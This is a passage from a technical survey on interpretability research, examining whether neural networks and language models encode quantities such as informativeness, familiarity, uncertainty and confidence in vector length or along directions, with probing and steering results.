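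The networks were gated recurrent units, or GRUs. A GRU has gates with values between 0 and 1 that control how much of each new input enters the state:

new state = (1 − gate) × old state + gate × new content

All the gates in a 64-unit network closed gradually over the sequence, so later tokens entered at a smaller scale. In a 1,024-unit network, individual gates closed sharply at particular positions. Each closure froze part of the state, so different positions had their own units.

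Csordás and colleagues built a simplified version of the gradual scheme, in which each token's scale is 0.4 times that of the one before. Suppose token A is (1, 0) and token B is (0, 1). The sequence A, B, A is stored as

1 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4)

The network recovers the tokens in order by finding the dominant one and subtracting it:

| Step | State | Dominant token | Amount subtracted |
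|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.16, 0.4) | A | 1 × A |
| 2 | (0.16, 0.4) | B | 0.4 × B |
| 3 | (0.16, 0) | A | 0.16 × A |

Because of this peeling, Csordás and colleagues call the scheme an onion representation. The ratio between scales has to be below 0.5 so that the earliest remaining token always dominates. With a ratio of 0.6, the sequence A, B, B, B would give B a total of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176, which exceeds the 1 for A, and the network would start with B instead of A.

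No direction in this state belongs to a single position. The first entry, 1.16, combines the A at position 1 with the A at position 3, so replacing it with a value from another sequence would affect both. Changing a single token requires knowing the scale of its position, which is 0.4 for position 2. Adding 0.4 × (A − B) turns the B there into an A and gives (1.56, 0), and peeling this state produces A, A, A.

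Csordás and colleagues swapped the contents of a position's directions and added a token difference at a position-specific scale, as described earlier. They also tried swapping directions for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the network then produced the intended sequence, averaged over five training runs.

| Units in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
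|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap directions for one position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Swap directions for neighbouring pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Add a scaled token difference | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Only the scaled difference works in the two smallest networks, and it needs position-specific scaling. Fixing the terms that relate scale to position, instead of learning them, reduced accuracy in the 64-unit networks from 87% to 21%.

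The scaled difference also works in the largest networks, which give each position its own directions, so its success alone doesn't establish a layered code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the scaled difference can imitate the large networks' gates because it learns a separate scale for every unit. The case for a layered code in the small networks therefore depends on the swaps failing, and they might have failed only because the method is unsuited to small networks.

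A control experiment makes that explanation unlikely. Normally, the network receives each token it produces as its next input, which lets it subtract that token from the state. Networks with 64 units trained without this feedback repeated the sequences almost perfectly. In these networks, swapping the directions for neighbouring pairs worked 95% of the time, and the scaled difference only 41%. So the swapping method can work in a network of this size, and the layered code is specific to networks that receive their own output.

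Probes gave similar results. In the 64-unit networks with feedback, a linear probe trained to recover the whole sequence at once from the final state was 1% accurate, and a small nonlinear probe was 4% accurate. A probe that removed one token at a time reached 97%. In networks of the same size without feedback, the linear probe reached 89%. Making a probe nonlinear may therefore not be enough to find a code that has to be read in stages, although a larger nonlinear probe might recover the sequence in one step by learning to do the subtractions internally.

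### From small networks to large models

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce codes that researchers may not be looking for. They also show which conditions matter, because the experimenters could change the readout or the feedback and retrain the network. They don't show how common such codes are in large models, where the conditions differ.

Orhan and Ma's networks received reliability directly, as the gain of their inputs. A language model gets no such signal with a question and has to compute its confidence from the content. Orhan and Ma's networks also had no normalisation in the hidden layer, and the main result changed when they added one kind of normalisation to the readout.

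Csordás and colleagues' networks had to compress the whole sequence into one vector. A transformer can use attention to retrieve earlier tokens separately, so it has less need for a compact summary. The layered code also lets a network access tokens only in a fixed order, which works for repeating a sequence but not for most uses of memory.

Csordás and colleagues argue that similar codes could still emerge in large models, because these represent an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream. However, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can represent linearly, and a linear readout can still recover, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Training may not find such an arrangement, but lack of space doesn't by itself force a model to use a layered code. The 64-unit networks without feedback support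 this, since they solved the same task with a linear code in the same number of units.

Some evidence suggests that transformers can use relative scale. *Order by Scale* reports that a small attention-only transformer encoded ordered relations as a weighted sum of vectors. In such a code, A + 0.5B could mean that A comes before B, and 0.5A + B the reverse. RMSNorm would preserve the distinction because it divides both contributions by the same number. Since this network was also trained on a controlled task, the result shows that the architecture permits such a code, but not that language models use it. In their 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues list the layered code only for GRUs.

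## What vector length tracks in trained models

In larger trained models, researchers often look for a length code by checking whether vector lengths correlate with a quantity such as informativeness or familiarity. Such correlations can arise because the training objective rewards them, or as a by-product of training for something else. In either case, the rest of the model may not use the length. Correlations can also come from confounds, such as a token's position in the text.

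### Word embeddings and information

A word embedding is the vector a model stores for each word in its vocabulary. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) found that the squared length of this vector tracks how much information the word conveys about its neighbours. The paper studied skip-gram with negative sampling, an older method that learns embeddings by predicting which words occur near each other.

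Seeing the word "the" barely changes which other words one should expect nearby, while seeing "dicrostonyx" (a genus of lemmings) changes it a lot. Oyama and colleagues measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p(w′|w), the distribution of words near w, and p(w′), the distribution in the whole corpus:

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) ln [p(w′|w) / p(w′)]

In their corpus of 17 million words, KL(w) was 0.04 for "the" and 10.31 for "dicrostonyx".

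The link to length comes from the way the model computes probabilities. Each word has an embedding u, and each possible neighbour w′ has a context vector v. The model makes the probability of finding w′ near the word proportional to a base rate times e^(u·v). Let u₀ be the embedding that would reproduce the distribution in the whole corpus. The farther u lies from u₀, the more the probabilities change, and for small distances the divergence grows with the square of the distance:

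2 KL(w) ≈ (u − u₀)ᵀ G (u − u₀)

Here G is the covariance matrix of the context vectors, with common words counting for more. It discounts directions in which the context vectors barely differ, because moving u in such a direction barely changes the probabilities. Oyama and colleagues then approximate u₀ by the average embedding ū and define ũ = G^½(u − ū), which turns the formula into

2 KL(w) ≈ ‖ũ‖²

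Suppose there are only two possible neighbours, equally common, with context vectors of 1 and −1. Then u₀ is 0 and G is 1. An embedding of 0.2 gives the neighbours probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. The true divergence is 0.0196, and the formula gives 0.02. Doubling the embedding to 0.4 roughly quadruples the true divergence, to 0.074. At an embedding of 2, the formula gives 2 but the true divergence is 0.60. The true divergence can never exceed 0.69 in this example, so squared length can keep growing after the information has almost stopped increasing.

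The formula applies to embeddings after centring and rescaling by G, but the relationship between squared length and KL divergence was close to linear even for raw embeddings. Among words that occurred more than 1,000 times, a linear fit had an R² of 0.83.

Word frequency is a confound. A word that occurs ten times has few recorded neighbours, so their distribution looks unusual even if the word is placed at random. To estimate this error, Oyama and colleagues shuffled the corpus ten times, computed each word's average KL divergence in the shuffled versions, and subtracted it from the original value. Doing the same for squared length would have required too much computation, because the embeddings would need retraining on every shuffled corpus. They instead subtracted the third-percentile squared length among words of similar frequency.

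They then tested whether each measure could distinguish proper nouns from verbs, and specific terms from general ones (such as "munchkin" from "cat"). The second test gave equal weight to pairs where the general term was more common and pairs where it was less common, so using word frequency alone scored 50%.

| Measure | Proper nouns or verbs (AUROC) | Specific or general term (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
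| KL divergence, raw | 0.65 | 57% |
| KL divergence, corrected | 0.83 | 64% |
| Squared length, raw | 0.66 | 59% |
| Squared length, corrected | 0.84 | 69% |

The correction improved the results on both tests. If length reflected only frequency, the correction should have made it useless for them. This is good evidence that the length of these embeddings tracks informativeness. The training objective does not require this relationship, which is a by-product of predicting neighbours through an exponential.

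Language models also end in a softmax, so the same derivation applies to the vector that their output weights multiply. Oyama and colleagues tested four models and found a roughly linear relationship in RoBERTa and Llama 2. However, they measured each vector's squared distance from a reference vector, not its length. In Llama 2, RMSNorm gives these vectors the same length r, apart from the learned gains. The squared distance between two vectors of that length at an angle θ is 2r²(1 − cos θ), which varies only with the angle, so the Llama 2 result is not evidence that vector length encodes information.

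### Sentence encoders and attention

Longer vectors count for more in a sum, so a model that added up word embeddings to represent a sentence would give informative words more weight. Modern sentence encoders do weight informative words more, but it isn't clear that they do so through length. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, studied transformers after contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of similar sentences together and pushes others apart. They estimated each word's influence on the sentence embedding with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to the word as its vector changes from a neutral value to its actual value. In one version of BERT, a word's information gain explained none of the variation in its influence before contrastive training and 32% afterwards.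 In a version that averages the token vectors, the share went from 24% to 23%, although the slope of the relationship doubled.

Length appears only in Kurita and colleagues' theoretical argument, which connects the length of word embeddings to information gain. They assume that the encoder compares sentences by dot product, but in practice encoders often use cosine similarity, which ignores length. They also leave out how a transformer changes each word's vector according to context.

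The output of an attention module depends on the lengths of its value vectors. The module computes one value vector for each token it attends to, multiplies each vector by that token's attention weight, and adds up the results. A weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.4, while a weight of 0.2 on one of length 5 contributes a vector of length 1. For this reason, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, analysed transformers using vector lengths as well as attention weights. Oyama and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that less informative tokens have shorter vectors.

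In a Pre-LN transformer, the attention module computes value vectors from a normalised copy of the residual stream. The length of a value vector therefore depends on the direction of the residual stream vector, not on that vector's length. This means a quantity encoded along a line in the stream can affect the length of a value vector one step later.

### Image embeddings and familiarity

*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) studies image networks whose embeddings are longer for familiar inputs. These networks learn, without labels, to produce similar embeddings for two altered versions of the same photograph. The training objective compares embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, so their lengths do not affect the score.

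Lengths change during training anyway. Moving an embedding z along its own direction changes no angles, so the gradient never points that way. Every update d is at right angles to z, and by Pythagoras' theorem it makes the vector longer:

‖z + d‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖d‖²

For example, adding (−0.8, 0.6) to (3, 4) gives (2.2, 4.6) and increases the length from 5 to 5.10. Inputs that resemble many training images receive more of these updates, so their embeddings should grow more. Draganov and colleagues simulated four classes, with about half the examples in the most common class and about a quarter in the next. The more common classes ended up with longer embeddings on average.

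They then trained two kinds of network, SimCLR and SimSiam, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Embeddings were slightly shorter for new CIFAR-10 photographs than for the training photographs, and much shorter for photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. When they trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the CIFAR-10 photographs had the shorter embeddings. This reversal makes it unlikely that the difference comes from features of one collection, such as stronger contrast, that lengthen any network's embeddings.

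Draganov and colleagues also found that classification accuracy rose steadily with embedding length on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet. They grouped images by embedding length and classified each one by its nearest neighbours, using only the angles between embeddings. The CIFAR-10 test images had about 50 human labels each, and people agreed more about images with longer embeddings. But familiar images may also be easier to classify and less ambiguous, so these results don't establish whether length tracks familiarity, ease of classification or ambiguity.

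The right-angle argument for why length might track familiarity treats each embedding as a point that can move freely. In a real network, training changes weights that all images share. A test image is never trained on, so the length of its embedding depends on weights trained on other images. In SimSiam, embeddings sometimes became shorter during training, even without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Draganov and colleagues attribute this to the shared weights. Adding weight decay shortens embeddings further, so absolute lengths aren't comparable between networks with different training settings.

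Length here is a by-product that researchers can measure but that the network doesn't use when it compares embeddings. It still affects learning, because the size of the gradient is inversely proportional to the embedding's length, so long embeddings change direction more slowly during training.

### Lengths trained to carry a quantity

In some networks, the designers chose a length code in advance. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, built networks from groups of units called capsules. The length of a capsule's output vector represents the probability that an object is present, and its direction represents properties such as the object's pose. A function compresses each capsule's total input s to a length between 0 and 1 without changing its direction:

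v = (‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)) · (s / ‖s‖)

A capsule network's squashing function shrinks an input of (3, 4) to length 0.96 and an input of (0.3, 0.4) to length 0.20, without changing their direction. Training pushes the length above 0.9 for objects that are present and below 0.1 for objects that are absent. The network uses these lengths to choose its answer, which is the object whose output capsule is longest. But the training loss is the same at 0.91 and 0.99 when an object is present, so the lengths are not guaranteed to be calibrated probabilities.

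Some face recognition systems use the length of an embedding to represent image quality. The training objective of MagFace (Meng et al., 2021) rewards long embeddings but also makes the classification test stricter as an embedding gets longer. The stricter test increases the loss slightly for a clear face and greatly for a blurred one, so clear faces end up with longer embeddings even though the training data contain no quality labels. The system still compares faces by the angle between their embeddings, and a separate step can use the length to reject poor images.

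Researchers can also add a length code after training. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) describes a detector for false statements by language models that multiplies each activation vector h by a factor containing a measure of uncertainty P:

h′ = (1 + λP) · h

The constant λ controls how much uncertainty lengthens the vector. With λ at 1 and an uncertainty of 0.5, the vector becomes 50% longer. If this lengthening helps the detector, then uncertainty is useful for detection, but the improvement doesn't show whether the language model's own vectors encoded uncertainty in their length.

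### Massive activations and attention sinks

Some of the largest differences in length within a language model depend mainly on a token's position. A massive activation is an entry of an activation vector that is far larger than the others, often by several orders of magnitude. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), earlier work found that massive activations occur in the same few entries across inputs, mostly at the first token or at delimiters, and that their values are nearly constant. The first-token vector in GPT-2 Medium described earlier, for example, has a length of 3,600.

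Massive activations also depend on the layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that they appear only in intermediate layers. A sudden rise in length at one layer may therefore be unrelated to the input's difficulty.

A massive activation can also make a vector's length insensitive to changes in the other entries. If a vector has 4,096 entries of size 1, its length is 64. Changing one entry to 1,000 raises the length to 1,002, and then doubling all the others raises it only to 1,008. The length now almost equals the size of the one large entry, so it can't be used to distinguish a length code from a line code along that axis.

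Averaging vector length over tokens also makes the result depend on the length of the text. Suppose the first token's vector has length 3,600 and every other vector has length 100. The average is 275 for a text of 20 tokens and 118 for one of 200 tokens. If the harder questions in a data set are also longer, average vector length will correlate negatively with difficulty even if difficulty has no effect on the length of any vector. Excluding the first token and delimiters avoids most of this problem, as does comparing only tokens at the same position and layer.

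Massive activations often occur together with attention sinks, which are uninformative early tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces the connection to normalisation. When one entry is enormous, dividing by the root mean square makes all the others tiny, so vectors such as (1000, 1, 2) and (1000, 2, 1) become almost identical. Attention can easily single out the resulting, nearly constant vector. The model uses the massive activation as a marker for certain tokens, since its value barely varies.

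Attention sinks can persist without massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes an experiment in which changing the attention module suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. A researcher who removes tokens with massive activations may therefore still have sink tokens in the data. Sink tokens can also make raw attention weights misleading, because a sink can absorb surplus attention while its value vector contributes little.

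### Hidden-state length in language models

Studies of language models disagree about whether uncertainty goes with longer or shorter vectors. They often measure uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found at most a weak relationship between vector length and entropy in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. Their main measure was curvature, the angle by which the path of activation vectors bends from one token to the next. Its correlation with entropy peaked at about 0.15, or roughly 2% of the variation, and the relationship with vector length was weaker or emerged only later. Since King and colleagues left out the first six tokens of each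 text, the massive activation at the first token is unlikely to have affected the entropies they predicted.

*The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger relationship in three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3 model. In the last quarter of the layers, the rank correlation between vector length and next-token entropy was 0.52 to 0.67, so longer vectors tended to occur with more uncertainty. But in Draganov and colleagues' image networks, they tended to occur with familiar, easily classified inputs.

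Zhang and colleagues interpret length as the intensity of reasoning. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector into a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They selected the features whose activation rose most when the model wrote out its reasoning instead of answering directly. Across all layers, length had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the activation of these features. But length and feature activation both tend to rise with depth, so depth alone could produce much of the correlation if it pools layers. Depth can't explain the correlation between length and entropy in the same way, because a token's final entropy doesn't depend on the layer where length is measured.

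The same paper also includes a theorem connecting length to reasoning features. If features are nearly at right angles, a vector's squared length is approximately the sum of its squared feature activations. The theorem assumes that reasoning adds new features without changing the existing ones, which would make the vector longer. Adding features unrelated to reasoning would lengthen it too. The theorem also concerns the average vector of a whole response, while much of the evidence concerns individual tokens. An average can be shorter than the vectors that go into it. For example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3.

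Zhang and colleagues suggest that important tokens have longer vectors because they need sharper differences between logits. But the models normalise the final vector before applying the output weights, so extra length cannot sharpen the logits. Sharper logits would also mean lower entropy, and Zhang and colleagues found that longer vectors went with higher entropy.

Token identity is a simpler explanation. Many of the long vectors in late layers belonged to words such as "if" and "but", which have many possible continuations. These words might have long vectors for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Comparing the vector lengths of the same word in high-entropy and low-entropy contexts would test this.

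A smaller experiment found the opposite relationship. In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) gave GPT-2 small three kinds of prompt: vague ones, ambiguous ones, and novel ones that combined technical terms in ways the model had probably never seen. The model's final activation vectors had an average length of 237 while it continued the novel prompts, compared with 246 for the vague prompts and 244 for the ambiguous ones. The novel prompts had the lowest average in 19 of 20 runs, but the difference from vague prompts was statistically significant in only four.

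The 19 runs are weaker evidence than they seem because every run used the same 45 prompts. If the 15 novel prompts happened to produce short vectors for some reason other than their novelty, repeating the experiment with them would give the same result. Korun also found that treating the 60 tokens generated from one prompt as independent inflated statistical significance by a factor of 4 to 16. Korun attributes the shorter vectors to lower confidence, but the experiment varied novelty and did not measure confidence.

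The stored embeddings of the generated words showed the opposite pattern, averaging 3.22 in length for novel prompts and 3.11 for the others. Korun attributes this to rarer words in the continuations of novel prompts, which fits Oyama and colleagues' finding that informative words have longer embeddings. Length comparisons on the same prompts can therefore give opposite results at a network's input and output.

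Architecture also affects length. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) found long vectors in a Gemma model, moderate ones in a DeepSeek model and short ones in a LLaMA model, and concluded that absolute lengths are not comparable between models. Normalising at different points in the network would be enough to cause these differences.

The number of tokens is also a confound when researchers use vector length to predict whether an answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues score each candidate response by adding up its vector lengths over all tokens and the upper two-thirds of the layers, then select the response with the highest total. This did better than the average response. But the total can be higher for a longer response even if its individual vectors are shorter. For example, in each layer, 200 tokens with vectors of length 100 add up to more than 150 tokens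 with vectors of length 120. Zhang and colleagues also found higher totals on difficult benchmarks, but models may write longer responses to those.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that solutions are wrong more often when they are long or when the model gives their tokens low probabilities. Once the prediction accounted for question difficulty, activations from early in the reasoning did little to help predict errors across different questions, though they could still help separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A convincing test of whether vector length predicts errors would therefore compare answers to the same question and control for token count and token probabilities.

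Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the long vectors affect accuracy by multiplying vectors above a length threshold by 0.1 in the last quarter of the layers. This reduced accuracy more than doing the same to an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. The result is evidence that tokens with long vectors are important for reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the model uses their length, because the tokens might matter for their content and happen to have long vectors. Shrinking a vector in the residual stream also makes every later update ten times as large relative to it, so the damage could come from those updates overwriting the content.

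## Reading confidence, difficulty and urgency out of language models

In language models, the relationship between activation vector length and uncertainty differs from study to study. A linear probe can use the whole vector, not just its length, by projecting it onto a learned direction. These probes predict stated confidence and correctness well, but a good score doesn't prove that the model uses a line code, because the probe's weighted sum can also recover some length codes and tuned codes.

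A probe's result is easier to interpret if we know which levels of the quantity the study included. If the data contain only very confident and very unconfident answers, all three codes produce two separate groups of vectors that a probe can tell apart. Intermediate levels are needed to see whether the projection rises steadily with the quantity. We also need to know whether the researchers compared the vectors' direction with their length, since the two often change together.

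### Stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports experiments on Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google. The model first answered trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. It then saw each question again with its own answer and rated its confidence in that answer on a ten-class scale, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). It answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

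The researchers recorded the residual stream at several tokens for 3,000 questions. For each token, they trained a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict the midpoint of the class the model chose, such as 0.85 for "Highly likely". The regression's R² on held-out questions was about 0.75 at the line break straight after the answer, but only about 0.2 at the last token before the answer.

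The instructions for rating confidence came after the line break, and a token in Gemma cannot receive information from later tokens. So the model had already computed something close to its eventual rating before the prompt asked for one. The low score just before the answer suggests that the rating depends on the answer as well as the question.

Token probabilities explain little of the variation in stated confidence. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens accounted for 8% of it, and six summaries of the token probabilities together accounted for 10%. Adding the activations at the line break to the six summaries raised this share by 38 percentage points. The average log-probability was still slightly better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75.

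That makes 48% in total, well below the R² of 0.75 in the other analysis. The difference may come from the ridge penalty, which the researchers fixed in one analysis and tuned in the other. The comparison also favours the activations, because they supply thousands of inputs and the summaries only six. A curved relationship between log-probability and stated confidence would also count as unexplained. Still, the gap is large enough that Gemma's ratings probably aren't just a report of its token probabilities.

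These probes covered all ten classes, so they are evidence about intermediate levels, although the model chose the high classes most often. A single R² for the whole range does not show whether the projection rises evenly from class to class.

### Which of these signals the model uses

The same researchers steered Gemma to find out where its ratings come from. They made a steering vector by averaging the activations for the 25 most confident answers and subtracting the average for the 25 least confident. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector cannot simply represent whether an answer is right. Adding the vector at the line break raised the model's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered that confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the colon just before the rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the last token before the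 answer or at the token after the line break.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the vector at the line break with one from a different question. A vector from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence question. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had smaller effects. The original question and answer stayed in the prompt, so the vector at the line break must carry some information about confidence that applies across questions.

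The researchers then blocked attention between particular tokens, using a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. When they stopped the final colon from attending to the line break, about 21% of the ratings changed. Blocking an irrelevant token changed about 10%, and so did blocking the question and answer. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect appeared at earlier layers. The model therefore seems to assess the answer at the line break and retrieve that assessment when it gives its rating.

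With the original, longer prompt, stopping the final colon from attending to the line break had no effect. More than a hundred tokens separate the two in that prompt, and some of them probably carry the information forward. The result was similar in Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Probes could decode confidence from the end of the reasoning as well as from the line break, and erasing the information at the line break alone did not disrupt the ratings.

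Probes also predicted Gemma's stated confidence at the token after the line break and at an earlier colon in the instructions, where steering had no effect. Attention can copy information to a token even if the rest of the network never uses it from there. A high probe score at one position is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the signal there.

The steering vector came from the two ends of the confidence scale, and the swaps used only the top three and bottom three classes. Larger steering vectors had larger effects, as expected if the model encodes confidence along a line. But the researchers did not test whether a vector from a question with medium confidence produces a medium rating.

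Steering changed both the length and the direction of the residual stream, and they also didn't test the two separately. At layer 25, the stronger of the two main settings added a vector 15% as long as the stream. Steering towards high confidence shortened the stream at the line break by 9%, and steering towards low confidence lengthened it by 10%. These figures imply that the high-confidence vector lies at about 130 degrees to the stream, so it points partly against it. The shortening alone probably doesn't explain the higher ratings, because Gemma normalises the stream before each module reads it. But later updates would change the direction of a shorter stream more easily.

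The vectors at the line break were also almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 for about 95% of pairs of questions. Each vector's length therefore nearly equals its projection onto their shared direction, so these data cannot rule out that length carries part of the confidence signal.

### Accuracy and stated confidence

A model can be overconfident even if its activations contain good information about how likely it is to be right. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked separately for signals of accuracy and of stated confidence in the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

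One study measured a model's accuracy on each question as the share of correct answers in 50 attempts, which gives a graded target. It took the activations from the end of a prompt that asked only for an answer. To measure stated confidence, it used a prompt that asked the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem. In Qwen2.5 7B, ridge probes reached an R² of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence on held-out questions.

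The two probes' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). On its own this is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Probes with perpendicular weights can even make identical predictions, for example if two units always have the same value and each probe reads a different one.

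Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for stated confidence and ten for accuracy, and removed each set from the activations. Removing the accuracy directions left a probe for stated confidence with 96–99% of its R², and removing the confidence directions left a probe for accuracy with 72–96%. Removing a quantity's own directions reduced its R² to about zero. This is much better evidence that the two signals are mostly separate. They are not fully independent, since the most strongly related combinations of the two sets of directions had a correlation of up to 0.40.

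The angle between the directions also depends on how researchers find them and on what the prompt asks. Miao and Ungar repeated the comparison using differences between average activations as the directions (high minus low confidence, and high minus low accuracy). The cosine between them reached 0.26 (75 degrees) when the prompt asked the model only to rate its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 (129 degrees) when it also asked the model to solve the problem.

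They call this reversal "reasoning contamination". But they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so written reasoning cannot have caused it. The request to do both tasks may have been enough to cause the reversal. A confidence direction found with one prompt may therefore mean something different with another.

Steering gave some of the clearest evidence for intermediate levels. Miao and Ungar added the confidence vector at seven strengths, expressed as multiples of the average length of the activation vector. The average confidence that Llama 3.1 8B stated for a set of mathematics problems rose at every step:

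| Strength | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (%) | 18 | 29 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 71 | 86 |

A vector built only from mathematics problems also worked on trivia questions, raising the same model's average from 6% to 77%. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5 7B, whose average on those questions rose only from 53% to 64%.

It is less clear what the vector represents. Miao and Ungar obtained high and low ratings for the same question by adding notes to the prompt, some of which told the model to be very uncertain or to keep most of its ratings below 20. The vector may therefore represent the instruction to sound unsure rather than the model's own assessment of the problem. The steering was also far stronger than in the Gemma experiments. Adding a perpendicular vector at strength 0.75 turns the stream by 37 degrees and makes it 25%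 longer, so these results do not separate the effects of direction and length either.

The accuracy signal is good enough to correct a model's stated confidence. Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to predict how likely the model was to solve each problem, then chose the steering strength that would bring its stated confidence to that level. On the mathematics problems, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 35 percentage points to 3 in Mistral 7B, and from 36 to 11 in Qwen2.5 7B. The activations evidently contained information about accuracy that the models' stated confidence did not reflect.

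### Right and wrong answers

Some research uses "confidence" for a signal that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers, regardless of what the model would say about them. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this signal in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Each model read questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, followed by a correct or an incorrect answer that the model had not written. Probes on the last token separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80 in the smallest model and up to 0.97 in the others.

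Cho and colleagues also tested how many directions carry the signal by giving the probe between 1 and 32, chosen for how closely they varied with correctness. Scores peaked with two to eight directions, but a single direction scored nearly as well. In Qwen2.5 14B, the AUROC was 0.93 with one direction and 0.95 with two. In GPT-2, it was 0.72 with one and 0.76 with three, then fell to 0.62 with 32. The probe probably overfitted to the limited number of labelled answers, so the fall doesn't show that the extra directions contain nothing relevant.

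Classifying a new vector by whether it was closer to the average vector for correct answers or the average for incorrect answers worked about as well as a trained probe. The line between the two averages is a natural candidate for a line code. But every answer was either right or wrong, so the experiment had no intermediate levels, and the same method would work if the vectors formed two clusters with no graded confidence in between. Cho and colleagues also compared the probes with vector length, which was a poor guide to correctness in the three models they report (AUROC 0.51 to 0.62).

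The internal signal was much better than the model's output on questions about common misconceptions, but only slightly better on ordinary questions. When Qwen2 7B was asked whether answers to TruthfulQA, a test of such misconceptions, were correct, its probabilities did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.48), while the distance rule reached 0.93. On science exam questions, the probabilities scored 0.95 and the distance rule 0.97. Misconceptions differ because the model may assign a high probability to a false answer that many people believe.

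These probes probably don't all detect the same thing. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA and tested it on three other collections of questions, its average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On a fourth collection, HaluEval, every TruthfulQA probe scored below chance. The lowest scored 0.18, meaning it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. Probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98 or higher, and the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost perpendicular.

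One explanation is that the probes partly detect properties of each collection, such as how people write its false answers. Exact wording is unlikely to be the cause within TruthfulQA, since a probe still reached 0.93 on unseen paraphrases. In the instruction-tuned models, training probes on several collections at once considerably raised the average AUROC on a held-out collection, to between 0.73 and 0.91.

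The direction also has some effect on what a model writes. Steering Qwen2 7B along it changed the error rate on TruthfulQA steadily, from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other. Steering along a random direction changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The effect is still small compared with how well the probe separates right from wrong answers, so much of what the probe detects may have little influence on how the model answers.

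### Predicting success before answering

Another group of probes predicts whether a model will answer correctly from the question alone. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took the activation vector h at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They averaged these vectors over the questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for the others, and used the difference w between the averages as the direction. The score for a new question is a projection:

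score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint of the two averages. A positive score means the vector lies on the side of the questions the model gets right.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared this score with two baselines. In one, the model stated its confidence as a percentage. In the other, a classifier received only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate model. The second baseline matters because some topics are harder than others, so a probe could succeed by recognising the topic. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral 7B, with the direction and the text classifier both trained on TriviaQA.

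| Test questions | Direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
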